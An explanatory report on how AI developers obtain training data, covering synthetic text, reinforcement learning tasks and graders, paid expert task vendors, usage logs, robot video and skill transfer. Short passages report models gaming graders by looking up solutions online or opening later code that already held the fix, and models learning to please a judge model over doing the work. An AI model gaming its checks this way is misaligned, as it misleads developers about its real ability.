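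The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two otherwise identical models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open questions, even after the other two had extra training in answering questions. Alibaba trained its similar-sized Qwen3 on at least 80 times as many tokens, but the SYNTH model came within 4.7 points of it on multiple choice and within 0.7 on open questions.

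Niklaus and colleagues got nearly the opposite result, with SYNTH scoring 10.0 and the best web dataset 13.8. They scored each model by which answer it rated most probable, while much of SYNTH teaches models to reason and answer when asked. They also trained on far fewer tokens. SYNTH therefore looks like an efficient way to make a small model that answers questions, but not a substitute for the web's breadth. Its creators report that their models lag on tests of broad web knowledge.

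### How much developers use

Only some developers say how much of their training text is synthetic. The figures count different things, but the shares are large:

| Model or dataset | Synthetic share |
|---|---|
| Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 | none in pretraining |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset | 30% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | about 40% |
| Arcee's Trinity Large | about 40% |
| K2-Horizon's training corpus | about 45% |
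| Pleias's models | 100% |

The shares for Nemotron-CC and Phi-4 come from Tramel. The share for Trinity Large assumes that all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into the 20-trillion-token mixture from which Arcee drew its training text. According to Arcee's technical report, about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rewritten web text. The rest included a trillion tokens in several languages and 800 billion tokens of code.

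Synthetic text can also ease shortages in particular languages. For one model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA translated English documents into twelve languages used in India. These translations and natural Indian-language text together made up 10% of a 100-billion-token training run. In tests on a related model, larger shares helped further, but each increase helped less. Translation supplies fluent text, but its content reflects what English speakers wrote about rather than what people wrote in those languages.

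### Can a model add information?

All these results seem to conflict with a simple argument that a model cannot give out information it never received:

1. A model's information about the world comes from its training text.
2. What it writes depends on the world only through that text.
3. Processing a text cannot add information about the world to it.
4. The only limit on what a new model learns from a text is the information in it.

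Conclusion: a model trained on generated text cannot do better than one trained on the original text.

Premise 3 is a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. If W is the world, T the original text and S the synthetic text made from it, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A million rewrites of the sentence about California will never reveal how much electricity the state generated in 2020. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the other premises.

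Premise 4 is the weakest because it leaves out the work of learning. The theorem describes a reader with unlimited time, who would draw every consequence from a text. The axioms of arithmetic already imply its provable theorems, so a proof adds no information in this sense, yet people and models can use a proof in ways they can't use bare axioms. A generator can likewise use computation to spell out what a page implies or put it in an order that is easier to learn. The textbooks from Tao and colleagues are good evidence for this, because the same sentences taught more when they were kept together as a book.

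However, computation can extract only a limited amount from a text. Yu and Xiong found that their method stopped improving models after about three rounds of new rewrites. Computation also can't recover a fact that the source neither states nor implies, and an unreliable generator may fill the gap with an error.

Premise 2 is false if the generator also learned from other text. DatologyAI warns that the model that wrote its continuations had been trained on far more than the experiment's 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge from outside them. The helper models behind SYNTH learned from the output of a leading model, so their questions and answers may draw on more than the 58,698 articles. A developer with a small collection of text can benefit a great deal from this added knowledge.

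But such knowledge probably explains little of the gain from rewriting. If it were the main cause, larger generators should have done much better than small ones, and they didn't. Yu and Xiong's method also closed 79% of the gap between repetition and fresh text when they rewarded the generator for sticking to the source, but only 39% without that reward. Borrowing knowledge from another model also doesn't enlarge the total supply. The developer of the most knowledgeable model has no better model to borrow from, and the borrowed knowledge originally came from some developer's training text.

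Premise 2 also fails when something outside the generator checks its output. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 equally plausible explanations for a fault in a machine, and an engineer finds out which is right. That result carries about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10) that may not have been in any text before. Someone who corrects an AI draft before publishing it also adds information, so AI text on the web is not purely recycled.

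Automatic checks take less effort than checks by hand. Tramel points out that developers can run synthetic code to see whether it works, which few other kinds of text allow. Strictly speaking, running a program only reveals what the code already implied, but it stops many errors from reaching the next model. Most prose has to be checked by hand, which takes far more effort than generating it. A check also only selects from what the generator writes, so it can't supply an answer the generator never produces.

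## Data from trial and error, paid experts and recordings

An automatic check can keep errors out of a training set. It can also score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces most of its own training data by practising tasks. Developers still need tasks for the model to attempt, and the web has few ready-made ones, so they build tasks, pay experts to write them, and record people at work.

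### How a model learns from its own attempts

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, explain that each task has an instruction and a grader. The model works on the task in an environment, the software it can act on, such as a copy of a program's code or a simulated website.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The developer gives the model the code from before a human programmer fixed it, a description of the bug, and the ability to edit and run files. The grader is a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The model makes 64 separate attempts. An attempt scores 1 if the failing tests now pass and the others still do, and 0 otherwise.

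In a simple version of the method, the training program compares each score with the average for that task. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25:

successful attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

failed attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The program then raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed attempts, in proportion to these differences. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing.

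Tasks therefore have to suit the model's current ability. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a good chance of managing that:

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 0.73

At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining, because better pretraining can enable a model to sometimes solve a task it would otherwise never solve.

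### Why good tasks are scarce

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how programming tasks were produced for a public collection called SWE-rebench. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. They kept changes that the project had accepted and that included a clear description of the problem and new or modified tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change to confirm that it made the failing tests pass and broke nothing else. Only 21,336 tasks remained, under 5% of the original number of changes.

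DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. If the model attempted each task 64 times, it would get about 1.6 million pass-or-fail results. At one bit each, these would take up 200 kilobytes, less than a photograph. The attempts themselves could easily run to hundreds of billions of tokens, so this stage of training is short of tasks with trustworthy results, not text.

Developers can make many more tasks by inserting bugs into working programs, for example by deleting a loop. But tasks built from real code changes better reflect the mistakes programmers make.

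*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that mathematics, formal logic, games, and factual questions with a known answer also allow automatic checks. It notes that a wrong solution may pass these checks, a problem that Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named as a top concern. Models have looked up solutions online, or opened a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Making a grader that resists such cheating usually takes many rounds of testing.

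### AlphaZero and the "era of experience"

In chess, tasks are very easy to create and check. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game. For any position, its neural network estimates how good each move is and who will win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead and play against itself. Each game ends with a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to predict that score better and to favour the moves that the search found strongest.

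AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), its training took about 44 million games over nine hours, which is nearly 1,400 games a second. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network, so most of the chips were producing data. Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved along with it, which kept the games at a useful level of difficulty.

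David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this approach will spread to most of AI. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people know. They also expect a strong model to outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, while data from the model's own attempts improves as the model does. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more while working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

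The AI proofs of 2026 strongly support this thesis for mathematics. Silver and Sutton's claim that developers have used up most high-quality human data, or soon will, is less well supported, because the largest disclosed training sets are less than half the size of the usable text on the indexed web.

For problems outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton propose measuring real-world results. An expert who rates a health assistant's advice can reward only advice they recognise as good, but tracking a user's sleep and heart rate might identify better advice that no expert would have chosen. These measurements are abundant, but they arrive slowly and have many causes. A person's sleep may improve because of the advice, a holiday or a new mattress, and the assistant can't repeat the same month 64 times with different advice. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems did not progress from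 simulations to open-ended problems. They expect agents that can act through computers to do so, but the case for this is still mostly an argument by analogy.

### Which stage produced the recent gains

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. They attribute all of the company's gains over about 18 months to later stages of training. By January 2026, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's best model as good as or better than a human expert's about 71% of the time on GDPval, the company's own test of more than 1,000 work tasks from 44 occupations.

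If this account is right, it is strong evidence that a developer can make great progress without pretraining a new model. That progress may still have needed new text, because the later stages include mid-training, in which a model continues to predict the next token of additional text. Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI used 5 to 10 trillion tokens for this, a third to two thirds of what Meta used to train Llama 3.

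Google's Gemini 3 is evidence that pretraining, the earlier stage, can still improve models. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* credits the model's gains to better pretraining, and reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's researchers to expect "rough vibes" after its release. Kourabi and Patel think Google used under 5% as much computation on post-training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still relatively little for Gemini 3. They also credit pretraining with significant gains at Anthropic and xAI.

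These accounts come from reporters and analysts, not from experiments that changed one training stage and held the other fixed. They are compatible, since OpenAI could improve an old base model for 18 months and still fall behind a competitor with a better base model. A stage's share of computation is also a poor guide to its share of the gains, because a small amount of reinforcement learning may bring out much of what a model learned in pretraining.

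### What developers pay for tasks

Developers buy tasks and environments from specialist firms, of which Kourabi and Patel count more than 35. Software engineers usually build the environment, while accountants, doctors or lawyers write the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer. Barber and Denain collected these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | $200 to $2,000 |
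| Unusually complex programming task | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

One of the largest sellers is Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (Zhidongxi, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Mercor got about 91% of its revenue from companies that build foundation models and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

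High prices may still be worth paying. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* compares the price of a task with the cost of training on it. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, then

500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480

Developers reuse tasks, and using one five times brings the total computing cost to $2,400. A badly made $200 task would therefore waste far more than $200. Mechanize sells such tasks. A developer that runs its own model probably pays less than $15 per million tokens, but even at a tenth of that price, the computation would cost more than the cheapest tasks.

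Quality control seems to limit the supply more than money does. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks. Another complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

### "A Stargate for Data"

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), Will DePue, who had recently left OpenAI, argues that AI needs a data project on the scale of its computing projects. He calls the internet a one-time subsidy, because people spent decades accumulating a training set that nobody had planned. Developers are now running short of this data and of hard tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of what they lack consists of companies' internal records and procedures that exist only in people's heads, which were never on the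 web.

Better algorithms cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, so DePue concludes that the speed of data collection will determine how fast AI automates the economy. DePue suggests surveying what data is missing, licensing private collections, persuading companies to stop deleting records, and running businesses at a loss for the data they produce.

DePue puts current spending with data vendors at about $7 billion a year and projects more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to roughly double every year. Mercor has recently grown faster than that, although it may be taking business from other vendors. Computation still costs far more than data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

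There are probably enough experts to spend the money on, though there could still be too few in any one specialty. If two thirds of $100 billion went to contractors at an assumed $100 an hour, it would pay for 670 million hours, or about 335,000 people working full time for a year. Mercor's chief executive says the company has more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

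The weakest step in DePue's argument is the claim that models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had as much data on them. Programming has plentiful text, but it also has tests that can check code in seconds. An error in a contract may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. More contracts would teach a model what lawyers write, but not necessarily which clauses hold up in a dispute.

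A reader who replied to the essay doubted that companies would sell their knowledge, because it gives them a greater advantage over competitors as it becomes scarcer. The reader expected large firms to insist that AI companies keep none of the firms' data. The reader preferred models that learn while working inside a customer's systems and send nothing back. This would sharply reduce the need to collect data centrally, but it depends on advances in how models learn after release.

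### Logs of people working with AI

AI companies already receive one kind of private data through their own products. When a programmer works with a coding agent, the log can record the request, what the agent did, and whether the programmer corrected it. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, a commentary for investors, describes a possible feedback loop in which Anthropic's Claude Code attracted many users early, their work supplies training data, and a better model attracts more users. It also quotes an argument that xAI could catch up the same way because it acquired Cursor, a popular coding tool.

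This theory about competition is plausible, but it includes no measurement of how much the logs improve a model. Kourabi and Patel offer some support by crediting user data with allowing Cursor and a similar company, Windsurf, to train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources.

Privacy law and customers' contracts limit the supply of logs, and the most valuable logs are likely to come from the firms with the strictest contracts. Logs are also an unreliable guide to whether a model's work was good, because a programmer may accept code with a hidden fault or reject good code out of habit. Logs are most plentiful where people already rely on AI, so they contain the least about work that models can't yet do.

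### Video, robots and laboratories

There is plenty of video to train robots on, but not much data from robots' own experience. Lorica reports that one robotics company trained on more than a million hours of human video, which is roughly what people upload to YouTube in a day and a half. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it, and a robot's hand has a different shape from a person's.

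Developers therefore have to convert the footage. In one project, researchers mapped people's movements onto a robot's body, inserted robot arms into the picture, and filtered the results. This turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video into more than 18,000 hours of training data in a robot's format. The extra hours are variations on the same human actions, much as a rewritten web page repeats the facts of the original. The researchers still combined them with demonstrations by real robots.

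Real demonstrations have to be recorded in real time, so one robot working non-stop would need two years to record 18,000 hours, while a fleet of 100 would need about a week. Adding robots can solve that problem, but it brings costs for machines, repairs and supervision that AlphaZero's simulated games did not have.

Laboratory experiments are slower still. A single biology experiment can take hours or days and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $1,000 each, 64 attempts would cost $64,000, over 100 times Mechanize's estimate for a programming task. Companies such as Periodic Labs are building their own laboratories anyway, because published results often disagree and leave out conditions that an experimenter can record. Small amounts of reliable data can be worth the expense. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, on a public collection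 of about 170,000 samples.

### Whether checkable skills carry over

How much of this data developers need depends on how far a model's skills transfer. If practice at mathematics made a model better at everything, developers could concentrate on subjects where answers are easy to check, but if each skill had to be learned separately, they would need tasks for every kind of work. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, and Mercor would profit from supplying tasks for all of them.

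In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of a pretrained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved competition mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended chat requests and was scored by a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The table gives results on one test of mathematics, one of programming and two of conversation.

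| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics practice carried over almost fully to programming, although the training set contained almost no programming tasks. It also improved conversation, with 45% of the gain from chat training on one test and 71% on the other. A similar model trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects scored about the same on conversation as the one trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

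The more surprising result is that chat training improved mathematics scores nearly as much as mathematics training did. Both kinds of training may have mainly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tests, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the experiment can't show whether a long training run that teaches new skills in one subject would also improve performance in another. Other language models judged the conversations, so those scores partly measure which answers such models rate highly.

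Practitioners also disagree. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer less well than others. The Information reports that many researchers see pretraining as the key to handling unfamiliar subjects. Silver and Sutton cite an argument that pursuing even one simple goal in a complex world could require a wide range of abilities.

Developers are also trying to extend checks to work that has no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses using language models as judges and giving them rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Experts can write a rubric for a legal memo even though no program can prove the memo correct. But a model judge can give bad answers high scores, and the harder a developer trains against it, the more the trained model may learn to score well instead of doing the work well.

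The strongest models seem to have uneven abilities, which fits partial transfer. In the same autumn that AI systems were proving famous conjectures, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.
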